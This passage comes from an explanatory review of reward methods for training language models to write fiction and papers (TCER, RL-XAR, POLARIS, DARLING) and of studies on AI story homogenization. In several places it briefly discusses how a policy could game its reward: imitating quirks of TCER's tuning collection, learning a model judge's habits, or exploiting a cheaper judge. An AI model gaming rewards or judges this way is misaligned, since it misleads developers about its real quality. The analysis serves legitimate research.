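| No reinforcement learning | 63.1 |
| Without the weight (1 − p)^λ | 62.7 |
| Correction only, without log p | 60.1 |

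Training on the correction alone left the model worse than before, probably because a ratio can be large even for a word that hardly ever fits. If tuning raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its log-ratio is well above the distinctive word's, although the tuned model would still choose it only once in a thousand times. In the full formula, log p lowers this word's reward to about −0.3.

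This protection is limited, because a word whose probability tuning raised from 0.00001 to 0.001 would still earn about +4.8 under the full formula, even with the small constant that the team adds to both probabilities to keep the ratio from growing too large. The policy would rarely try such a word, but doing so could raise the average for the whole text. The easiest way to exploit TCER may therefore be to imitate the quirks of the tuning collection.

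Results for other values of k and λ fit the worked example. With both set to 1, where the correction is too weak to put the distinctive word ahead, the model scored lower than one trained with the plain self-reward on six of nine measures. The paper's settings, k = 3 and λ = 2, did best on all nine. The team compared settings on the same benchmarks used for its main results, which probably inflated those results. The effect should be small, since neighboring settings scored between 66.5 and 67.3 on literature.

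### Does TCER keep the writing varied?

The paper's only measure of diversity is token entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more possible next words. Entropy fell during training with either reward, but more slowly with TCER. This supports the claim that the correction slows the narrowing of word choices.

It is much weaker evidence about whether the stories differ. A policy could spread its probability across "grey", "cold" and "restless" for the sea and still write the keeper's brother drowning in every story. Wang and colleagues did not compare the plots of several stories written for the same prompt. They also did not test for the sameness across different models that other researchers have measured.

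The team tested whether TCER gives higher rewards to better sentences. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked at least five outstanding sentences from a text, and Gemini combined their choices. Across 10,000 texts, the plain self-reward scored the chosen sentences slightly lower than the others (−1.11 against −1.08), while TCER scored them higher (−0.80 against −0.93). When the team took the same number of top-scoring sentences from each text, those sentences included 20.7% of the judges' choices under the plain self-reward and 35.8% under TCER.

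TCER therefore still missed nearly two-thirds of the lines the judges chose. The paper doesn't report a random baseline, which could be similar to the plain self-reward's result. In one story printed in the paper, about a superhero whose power is insulting people, the judges chose 5 of 19 lines, so random picks would find about 26% of them. The top five lines under either reward included only one of the judges' five. TCER scored "The rest of us have feelings too, you know" highest, but the judges hadn't chosen it.

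### Where the standard of quality comes from

TCER needs no preference labels and no judge during training, but it does need a collection of writing that somebody has decided is good, because p and q differ only through tuning on that collection. The team tuned on half of each collection and used the other half for prompts and reference texts.

The collection behind the Qwen result, DeepWriting, comes from the team that built DeepWriter-8B. It includes classic literature from Project Gutenberg and upvoted stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum that supplied LitBench's pairs. Reddit votes therefore help set the standard here too, although no reward model learns to predict them. The standard is only partly human, because DeepWriting also includes texts from WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-written texts from LongWriter. When Wang and colleagues tuned and trained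 on the LongWriter collection alone, a language model had written the texts that set the standard.

DeepWriting also contains plans that a language model wrote for the finished texts. Each plan was revised step by step, and changes were kept if they made the finished text easier to predict, much as VR-CLI rewards plans for a novelist's chapter. Phrases such as "Hmm... maybe I can" were deliberately encouraged to make the plans sound like human thinking. If these plans were part of the tuning, TCER would reward those phrases as distinctive. The judge criticized a lengthy planning section in one printed response from the model trained with the plain self-reward, which suggests that the model had learned to write such plans.

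Language models judged all the writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored WritingBench and LongBench-Write, and GPT-4o scored HelloBench, which includes the narrative test. Wang and colleagues state in the conference paper's checklist that they used no human annotators. The policy never trained against either judge, which makes it harder to explain the gains as reward hacking. But the tuning collection contains text written by language models, and a policy that learned their habits could score well with a judge that has similar ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may be biased. They also acknowledge that a reward based on the model's own probabilities is limited because it can only bring out abilities the model already has.

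## RL-XAR and POLARIS: human-written texts as the standard

TCER's collection of good writing affects the reward only by changing a model's word probabilities during tuning. Two methods from 2026 use human texts more directly. RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics), from researchers at Meta, uses passages by expert writers to decide what a judge's rubric should contain. POLARIS, from a team at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, adds a published story to each group of stories that GRPO compares. A language model still does the scoring in both methods.

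### Filling a gap in a published paper

Meta first described RL-XAR in September 2026 in a blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*. One of the researchers, Jason Weston, claimed on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the full account in October in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

They started by testing existing judges. They took a well-written computer-science paper, removed its abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement from the rest. The replacement had to stay within about 15% of the original's length, because without a limit models wrote two or three times as much and tended to score higher for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Each judge compared the original with the replacement in both orders and picked the better one.

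The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The judges then scored each section against a rubric that a model had generated for that paper, and the model's section scored higher every time. The blogger's judge favored model-written text almost as consistently.

The rubrics may explain much of the 100%. The basic instructions for generating them, which Meta prints in full, are to list the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey. A model that has read the whole paper can cover every item, while the paper's author left most of them for other sections. Li and colleagues found that these rubrics rewarded a "mini-paper" inside each section. So at least part of the judges' preference for model-written text may be a preference for completeness.

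### Revising the rubric until the expert wins

To repair the rubrics, the team used Kimi K2.6 to revise the instructions that generate them. Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's own models, wrote the replacement sections, generated the rubrics and scored the texts. In each round, Kimi received the current instructions, the average scores, and a list of the cases where the expert had done worst against the model, with a one-line reason for each score. It then rewrote the instructions to widen the expert's lead. The team prompted it to do this by rewarding genuine quality rather than superficial tells, and it never saw the texts.

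The optimizer worked from 32 sections of eight papers, and the team checked its progress on 20 sections of five others. On those five papers, the experts' sections initially averaged 3.4 out of 10 and the model's 7.6, a gap (experts minus model) of −4.2. The gap turned positive in the fourth of seven rounds and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The experts' average rose to 5.0 while the model's fell to 2.7, so about three-quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. The +2.76 is the highest of several measurements on only five papers, so it is probably a little too high.

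The revised instructions give the most weight, 35% to 40%, to keeping each section within its proper scope. A single detail that belongs elsewhere caps this criterion at 5 out of 10, so with a weight of 40%, an otherwise perfect section would drop from 10 to 8. A generic section that stays within its scope loses nothing on this criterion.

Some of these rules would fail good papers. Under the instructions, any mention of the paper's own method in a related-work section is a critical failure. But the related-work section in Meta's report mentions RL-XAR twice to explain how it differs from earlier methods, as such sections commonly do. The rule may help catch a fault that models commit all the time, but it doesn't describe expert writing well in general.

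### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model scored each attempt against a rubric generated with the revised instructions. Moonshot wrote down what it wanted from Kimi K2, whereas this team used the comparison with experts to decide which instructions to keep. After the first round of training, the team searched for new rubrics that favored the experts over the newly trained writer, then trained it again on both sets of rubrics. It used a third set only for testing.

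For stories and Wikipedia articles, the team ran one round. In the story task, the writer gets about 2,500 words of a novel and has to write the next 300. The test novels are lesser-read works by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and the articles had passed Wikipedia's quality review. GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, with the human text always set at 10.

| Task | Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | RL-XAR | Best other model |
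|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.60 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The score for papers is the lowest of the writer's scores on the three sets of rubrics. The separate scores reveal more:

| Writer of the paper section | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
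| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the writer outscored the human experts on the first rubrics, but it had developed a fault that the untrained model didn't have and scored only 7.0 on the second rubrics. A second round fixed this. On the third rubrics, which it never trained against, the final writer scored 1.2 points higher than the untrained model and tied with Claude Opus 5.5. That is impressive for a model with 27 billion parameters, particularly as the team had designed the third rubrics to expose this writer's remaining faults.

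The story score of 8.2 is less secure because it was measured after a single round, on the same rubrics the writer trained on. At that stage, the paper writer scored 11.0 on one set of rubrics and 7.0 on the next. The story score might also fall considerably on a second set.

People preferred the trained writer's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. Chance would very rarely produce such lopsided results, but nobody compared the trained model's texts with the experts' originals or with those of a leading commercial model. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the researchers made the 18 judgments of paper sections themselves, reading sections written for their own papers. The October report describes the story comparison as an author study too, so the researchers appear to have made all 38 judgments. The comparisons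 were blind, but someone who had worked on the problem of mini-papers could probably often guess which section was which. When Novaknown's article appeared, nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

### Long sentences and missing facts

The trained story writer's sentences averaged 27 words, against 17 in the novels, a fault that its rubric score didn't reflect. The team therefore tried a second reward, computed by a program, that compares 12 measurable features of each story with the same features of the author's passage. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the author's value, based on the spread among human texts, and steadily fewer as it moves further away. The rubric reward is then multiplied by the average of the 12 marks.

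| | Human | Untrained | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Before training, the model wrote shorter sentences than the novelists and used fewer semicolons. After training, its sentences were much longer than theirs and it used far more semicolons. It seems to have exaggerated the signs of a literary style. The program corrected most of this, which changed the rhythm of the prose a great deal, but the average score GPT-5.6 gave using the rubric stayed at 8.2.

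Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia articles partly to the judge used in training, which they think was too weak. A good rubric can fail with a weak judge. With the learned story rubrics, GPT-5.6 as judge scored the novelists 4.5 points above Muse Spark 1.1, while Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.8 points below it.

But the judge used in training was a larger model. It scored the human texts higher by a little under half of GPT-5.6's margin on both stories (2.2 points against 4.5) and Wikipedia (1.1 against 2.6), so its weakness doesn't explain why Wikipedia went so much worse. Missing knowledge is a likelier cause. The writer got an article's title and a section heading, with no sources, and a small model can't learn from a rubric facts such as when an obscure lighthouse was built.

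### A human story in every group

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) set out to cheaply train a small model to write long fiction. They started from Qwen3.5-9B and used 1,388 stories, none over 4,000 words, from 100 anthologies they had bought. For each story, a language model wrote a prompt that might have produced it. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost just under $500, including fees for the judge.

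The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gives a story up to 100 points across six strengths and deducts up to 151 across ten kinds of fault. It can add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric doesn't cover. The team chose three of the faults (generic language, predictability and overwrought prose) by comparing model-written stories with human ones. They added overwrought prose after models trained to show the strengths began to produce it. Separate penalties cover repetition and the wrong length.

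For each prompt, the policy writes five stories, and the team adds the human story as a sixth member of the group. They call this human-reference injection. The judge scores all six, but only the policy's own five count towards the mean and the standard deviation. (TCER includes the reference text in the mean.) The human story's advantage is

advantage = weight × (human reward − mean of the five) / standard deviation of the five

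The weight rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. The update then treats the human story as if the policy had written it, and makes the story's word choices more likely when the story's advantage is positive.

Suppose the five lighthouse stories receive rewards of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the human story receives 0.70. The standard deviation of the five is about 0.071, so the human story's advantage is 0.4 × 0.20 / 0.071, or about +1.13. The policy's best story gets +1.41. If the policy's stories later become so similar that they receive 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, its best story gets +1.58 and the human story gets +12.6. The human text therefore has the most influence when the policy's own stories are hard to tell apart, which is when ordinary GRPO has little useful left to learn from.

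If the judge gives the human story only 0.45 in the first group, the story's advantage is −0.28, and training pushes the policy away from it. Training pushes the policy toward the human story only when the judge scores it above the policy's average.

### What the human stories added

To see how much the injected stories contributed, the team trained a second model with the same rubric and judge but no human stories in the groups. They trained a third model only to predict the human stories. GPT-5.4 scored the models' outputs with the training rubric and with EQ-Bench Longform, a related but separate rubric.

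| | Training rubric | Training rubric, requests for 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Prediction of the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |
| The human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

Training without any human stories in the groups produced about 93% of the total gain on the training rubric. Adding the stories contributed 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests. The team trained each version only once, so even the larger difference could partly be luck. Most of the gain came from the judge and its detailed rubric, so POLARIS is better evidence for them than for the human references.

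POLARIS ranked third of 14 models in pairwise comparisons on another set of prompts, EQ-Bench Creative, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, and Rajendhran and colleagues note that it wasn't favoring itself, since it ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS. But Gemini 3 Flash had also supplied the reward during training, so POLARIS had learned to write what that judge scores highly. When GPT-5.4 scored stories from the same benchmark, both Gemini models scored higher than POLARIS.

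In a small human evaluation, independent of these judges, two annotators rated texts without knowing which model had written them. Based on their ratings, POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, counting a tie as half a win, with an uncertainty range of 55% to 80%. It won 51.2% against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

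The annotators praised the model's voice and how well it followed the prompts, but complained of overwrought, jargon-filled prose and contradictory details. The rubric penalized overwrought prose, but the model still produced it. Nobody asked the annotators to compare POLARIS with the version trained without human stories, or with the human stories themselves.

### Longer stories and memorized ones

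The team trained POLARIS on stories of at most 4,000 words but tested it on requests for up to 12,000. On the longest requests, its score fell to 44.1, while the untrained model's fell to −11.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's to 24.6. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than POLARIS, at 47.1, but wrote only 36% of the length requested.

POLARIS wrote 72% of the requested length. At that rate, a request for 12,000 words would produce about 8,600, so "three times the training length" describes the longest request better than the longest story. Even so, keeping a story coherent at twice the length of anything in training is an achievement for a model this small. Its stories scored far below human stories of that length, which scored 71.4.

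Training a model to make particular stories more likely could also teach it to recite them. The team gave POLARIS 500 of its training prompts and compared the outputs with the original stories. No output shared a run of 50 tokens with its original. The team then made recitation easier by also supplying each story's opening and the reasoning text paired with it in training. About 17% of these outputs shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the original, and between 6% and 7% reproduced 2,048 tokens exactly.

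The model can therefore recite some of the stories, although someone with only the prompt is unlikely to get it to. The injected examples may not be the only cause. Each story appeared about once in POLARIS's training, and models seldom memorize several pages word for word from a single exposure, so Qwen3.5-9B may already have memorized some of them. The audit covered only POLARIS, so it can't confirm this. The team decided to keep the human stories private and to restrict access to the model trained on them.

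### Is the expert's text better?

Li and colleagues count a judge as wrong whenever it prefers the model's section to the expert's, which assumes the expert's section is always better. On that assumption, the judges in their first test were wrong in most comparisons. But if the model's section was sometimes better, some of those verdicts were right, and the revised rubrics led judges to reverse them.

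The report includes no human comparison of the original sections with the models' replacements, which could have settled this. In Gurung and Lapata's early tests, readers always preferred the novelist's chapter, though they were comparing it with the work of small models from 2024. A prize-winning novelist's next 300 words are probably not often worse than a model's. A related-work section might be worse more often, since good researchers sometimes write one in a hurry.

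The choice of papers also weakens the premise. People had vouched for the quality of the stories and Wikipedia articles by awarding a prize or reviewing the article. For papers, Muse Spark 1.1 rated 400, and the team used the 13 highest-rated to develop the rubrics. An "expert" paper here is therefore a human paper that a language model rated highly, even though the study starts from the failure of language models to recognize expert writing. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a judge may rank human papers sensibly and still be misled by a model's fluent summary.

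The POLARIS scores suggest that judges don't always prefer model-written text. With the detailed rubric, GPT-5.4 scored the human stories at 68.7, Claude Opus 4.6's at 61.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 57.5. It scored only its own stories above the human ones, at 72.4. On the longest requests, it scored its own stories at 59.5 and the human ones at 71.4. A preference for its own style could explain the 72.4, but Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 above the human writers in pairwise comparisons.

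### Quality or human origin

The optimizer in RL-XAR succeeds when the human text scores higher, whatever the reason. A rubric that only detected human writing would also have raised the gap from −4.2 to above zero and done equally well on the five held-out papers. The rising gap therefore doesn't show that the rubric measures quality.

This is a known danger with such pairs, and it may be why Xia and colleagues' first reward model failed. Meta's method is partly protected because the optimizer never sees the texts and has to express the difference as written criteria, which people can read and dispute. One such criterion, "Leave the results for the results section", is a standard of quality, even if it is sometimes wrong.

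Li and colleagues tested their rubrics on human papers of high, medium and low quality. The experts outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on the high-quality papers, 0.95 on the medium ones and 0.37 on the low ones. If the rubrics only detected human origin, these leads should have been about the same, so the rubrics evidently measure something else as well. However, the quality ratings apparently came from Muse Spark again, so the test shows that the rubrics favor the human papers that a language model considers good. Even the low-quality papers beat GPT-5.6, which could mean that GPT-5.6 writes poor sections or that the rubrics give some credit for human habits.

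The second set of rubrics is the strongest evidence against the detector theory. It scored eight of the ten models, including the untrained Qwen model, above the human experts, so it fails the test that Li and colleagues set for existing judges. The team built it to expose the faults of one trained writer, and it seems to measure those faults.

Pairs in which people wrote both texts, like those in LitBench, would be a much better test of whether a rubric measures quality or only human origin. A rubric that only recognized human writing couldn't identify the better text in such a pair. Meta's report includes no such test.

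The program that compares sentence length and punctuation rewards resemblance to the author's passage, so a story with much shorter sentences loses points even if they make it better than that passage.

### Can a text outscore its references?

Neither method caps the reward at the human level. In RL-XAR, the experts' sections averaged only 5.0 out of 10 on the first learned rubrics, and the trained writer scored higher on them. In POLARIS, the judge can rank one of the policy's stories above the human one.

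But a higher score is good evidence of a better text only if the rubric covers what makes the text better, and RL-XAR searches only for new criteria on which the experts beat the current writer. Suppose the trained model and the novelist both let the lighthouse keeper explain his grief too plainly. The search isn't designed to find a fault they share. If the model then learns to leave the grief unspoken, no existing criterion rewards the improvement. The next round might even add a criterion that penalizes it, because the novelist would now score higher on openly expressed feeling.

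Li and colleagues compare the procedure to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Training ends when the second network can no longer do so. RL-XAR is likewise meant to stop when the search can't find a rubric that favors the experts. By then the writer has caught up with them on every quality the optimizer could describe and the judge could recognize. That would be a considerable success, but it would fall short of the "superhuman text" in the title of Meta's September post.

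POLARIS has a different problem with models that already write well. Its human stories help because the judge usually scores them well above stories by a 9-billion-parameter model. If a developer applied the method to GPT-5.4, whose stories both judges rated above the human stories overall, the human story would often have a negative advantage. Training would then push the model away from the stories in the anthologies.

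*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses an expert grader instead of a fixed set of texts. The expert critiques and scores short stories, and a model then writes a rubric that helps a cheaper judge reproduce the expert's scores. When the policy starts to exploit the cheaper judge, training stops until the expert has assessed new stories. An expert can give credit for something no earlier writer tried, but has to keep reading as the policy changes, whereas the novels on Project Gutenberg are free and already written.

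## Why AI stories resemble one another, and whether judges are the cause

A judge usually scores one story or compares two, so it can't detect that a model has written a thousand others with the same plot. Homogenization, the narrowing of outputs towards the same plots, phrases and styles, can therefore get worse while every score rises. Researchers need many stories to measure homogenization, and they need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training to explain it.

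### Plots that models share

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human-written stories from published anthologies with 51,336 stories by language models. As in POLARIS, which shares some authors with *StoryScope*, a model wrote a prompt to match each human story. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from each prompt. The stories averaged about 4,750 words.

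To compare storytelling rather than wording, the team had GPT-5.1 reduce 600 of the stories to outlines of their characters, plot, timeline and so on. GPT-5.1 then looked for differences between the versions and turned these into questions with fixed answers, such as how often a story jumps across time. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, or features, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, Gemini's agreement with human checkers, corrected for chance, was 0.84 out of 1.

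A classifier then learned to tell human stories from AI ones using only the 257 features that don't concern style. It scored 93.2% on prompts it hadn't seen. This score (macro-F1) counts the human and AI groups equally, so the classifier couldn't do well by calling everything AI. With all 304 features it scored 96.0%, and with just 30 it scored 84.8%. A detector that reads the raw text scored 99.9%, so StoryScope's features aren't the best way to catch AI fiction, but they do show how it differs:

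| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The story has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

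Editing the prose hardly changes this. When Gemini rewrote the clichés and purple passages in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A model that learned to avoid every phrase on a list of AI mannerisms could still explain its themes and leave out subplots.

The five models' stories also resemble one another. When the team treated each story's features as coordinates, the two most different models were still slightly closer to each other than any model was to the human writers. The human stories were about a fifth more spread out around their average than a typical model's stories, though this compares thousands of writers with one model at a time. The human story was the most unusual of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The 57.8% probably overstates the difference, because the team measured how unusual a story was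 by its distance from the nearest 25 stories in a collection that is five-sixths AI.

### Measuring sameness

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition across 25 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The team converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

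It's hard to know how bad a similarity score of 0.8 is. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much more varied people's answers would be.

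The two teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example. When asked for a metaphor about time, the study's 25 models seemed to give two clusters of answers, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. Schaeffer's team repeated the request with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, followed by many rarer comparisons. In a set of the original team's responses, from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. If anything, the correction makes the answers look more alike, although time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried.

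To summarize such a distribution, the team used the effective number of ideas:

effective number = e^(−sum of share × ln share)

If eight of ten stories take place in a lighthouse, one in a bakery and one in a library, there are three settings, but the effective number of settings is 1.9 because two of them appear only once each. Among answers that each used only one metaphor for time, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

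### Judges when readers disagree

Jiang's team also tested whether judges recognize that several answers can be equally good. For each of 750 answers, 25 people gave a rating from 1 to 5. The team compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, scores from four LLM judges, and how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. All three measures tracked the human average less well when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed.

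Some of this drop is unavoidable. When the human averages barely differ, small errors by a judge can change the ranking, and the averages themselves are less certain when ratings vary widely. The finding still matters for training. If readers like two lighthouse stories equally but a judge consistently scores one 7.1 and the other 7.0, GRPO can push the policy strongly towards the first. A judge could therefore narrow the range of stories a policy writes without ever preferring a bad one. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any models to test this, and they leave the cause of the sameness open.

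### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to find out why AI stories are so similar. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 results. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

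The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for these words there. The table gives their frequency per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Contemporary novels | Web fiction used in pretraining | Fiction used in later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

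Elias is rare in pretraining data, the existing text that a model learns to predict, so word frequency there can't by itself explain the stories. Frequency in the later training data can't either, because only about 4% of the stories in it contain any of the 11 words. The share rises at each stage, though, from 3.0% of the stories used for instruction tuning (training on sample responses) to 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

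This makes preference training a possible cause, since it can strongly favor a kind of text that is uncommon in the data. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning text in each preference pair. If the losing texts mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to favor lighthouses. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and so towards harmless stories about lighthouses.

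The name "Elara" suggests that training on other models' output is another cause. The name is almost absent from novels and web fiction but fairly common in the later training data, so language models probably wrote many of the stories that contain it. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that synthetic text may have spread the same habits between companies. Repeatedly training on model output can also remove rare features. In simulations with simple statistical distributions, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly fitted a model to its own filtered output. When each new batch replaced the old data, the rarest component vanished at two of three sample sizes. Keeping the old data slowed the loss. Nobody has shown how much of the sameness in fiction comes from training on model output.

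### One model at four stages

The most direct evidence on the stages of training comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They took four saved versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model after pretraining, then the model after instruction tuning, after preference training and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each version continued the same human-written stories from the same points, five times each. The table shows results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

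| Writer | Unevenness of topic shifts | Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | Variety of style for the same opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 | – |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After preference training | 0.081 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the distance in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by the average distance. It is high when a story dwells on one thing and then jumps to another, and low when the story moves in even steps. The other two measures use embeddings trained to represent style instead of content.

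Preference training had the clearest effect, roughly halving the variety among continuations of the same opening, while the last training stage changed almost nothing. Variety across stories fell most during instruction tuning, but the base model's stories varied far more than those of human authors, so much of this fall may have been an improvement. The prompt format also changed at that step, because the base model received only the raw text, and this could account for part of the difference.

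Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human continuations, but 47% of the base model's and only 7.5% of the final model's. The final model also wrote in much the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a free self-publishing site. In before-and-after comparisons, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all showed less emotional intensity and more uniform topic shifts after training, but these comparisons didn't separate the training stages. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the stories felt flatter.

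The base model's output is varied, which is evidence that pretraining didn't cause the narrowing, although it may influence which stories remain once later training has narrowed the range. Schaeffer's team found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse, so part of the sameness after training is a default that users can override.

### The judge's share

Judges may make AI stories more alike in several ways, but people's own choices can too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators tend to favor responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted those annotators perfectly would therefore still give conventional text higher scores. The same paper notes that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models' output is more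 varied than the texts they are meant to match.

In *Narrative Flattening*, the preference stage used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected texts without a separate judge scoring new ones. The team didn't examine what those pairs favored, so the results can't separate the effect of the choosers' taste from the effect of the training method.

An experiment from Meta shows that training against a learned reward can make a model's answers less varied. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward model that scored only quality. The model's average fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on a benchmark that counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to a request. The average for a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

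Even so, the reward model's taste may not have caused the similarity. GRPO trains a model to maximize its average reward, and under almost any judge the model can do that by always writing the single best-scoring story. Details of the algorithm also matter. In the same study, with the same reward model and an added reward for diversity, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised the number of different answers from 3.35 to 5.49.

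These studies therefore don't show how much of the sameness comes from the judge, because none of them ran the two experiments needed to find out. Researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same algorithm and prompts but different judges, including human readers, and compare how varied the stories are. They would also have to check whether models from different companies become more alike when they train against the same judge.

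### Rewarding a text for being different

If ordinary rewards ignore the rest of the group, one remedy is to include it. Meta's method, called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), multiplies each text's quality score by its diversity:

reward = quality × share of the other texts that differ from it

A classifier is trained on human-labeled pairs of texts to classify whether two texts differ in meaning. Suppose four lighthouse stories score 8, 7, 7 and 6 for quality. In the first two, the keeper's brother drowns, while the other two each have their own plot.

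| Story | Quality | Differs from | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother drowns, first version | 8 | 2 of 3 | 5.33 | −0.42 |
| Brother drowns, second version | 7 | 2 of 3 | 4.67 | −1.08 |
| The lamp attracts a strange ship | 7 | 3 of 3 | 7.00 | +1.25 |
| The keeper forges the logbook | 6 | 3 of 3 | 6.00 | +0.25 |

If the reward were based on quality alone, training would reinforce the first story and discourage the last. Here it does the opposite, even though the last story is the weakest. Multiplying the quality score by the score for unusualness limits this problem, because a text with a quality score near zero gets almost no reward, however unusual it is.

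Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested diversity-aware preference training with DivPO, a 2025 method that builds preference pairs by choosing the most distinctive of the good responses as the winner and the least distinctive response as the loser. A related 2025 method by Chung and colleagues, designed for creative writing, instead adds a term for deviation to the training formula. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column counts different answers, and the last two show language models' judgments of creative writing.

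| Training | Different answers | Arena-Hard win rate | EQ-Bench Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 7.1% | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 61.1% | 659 |
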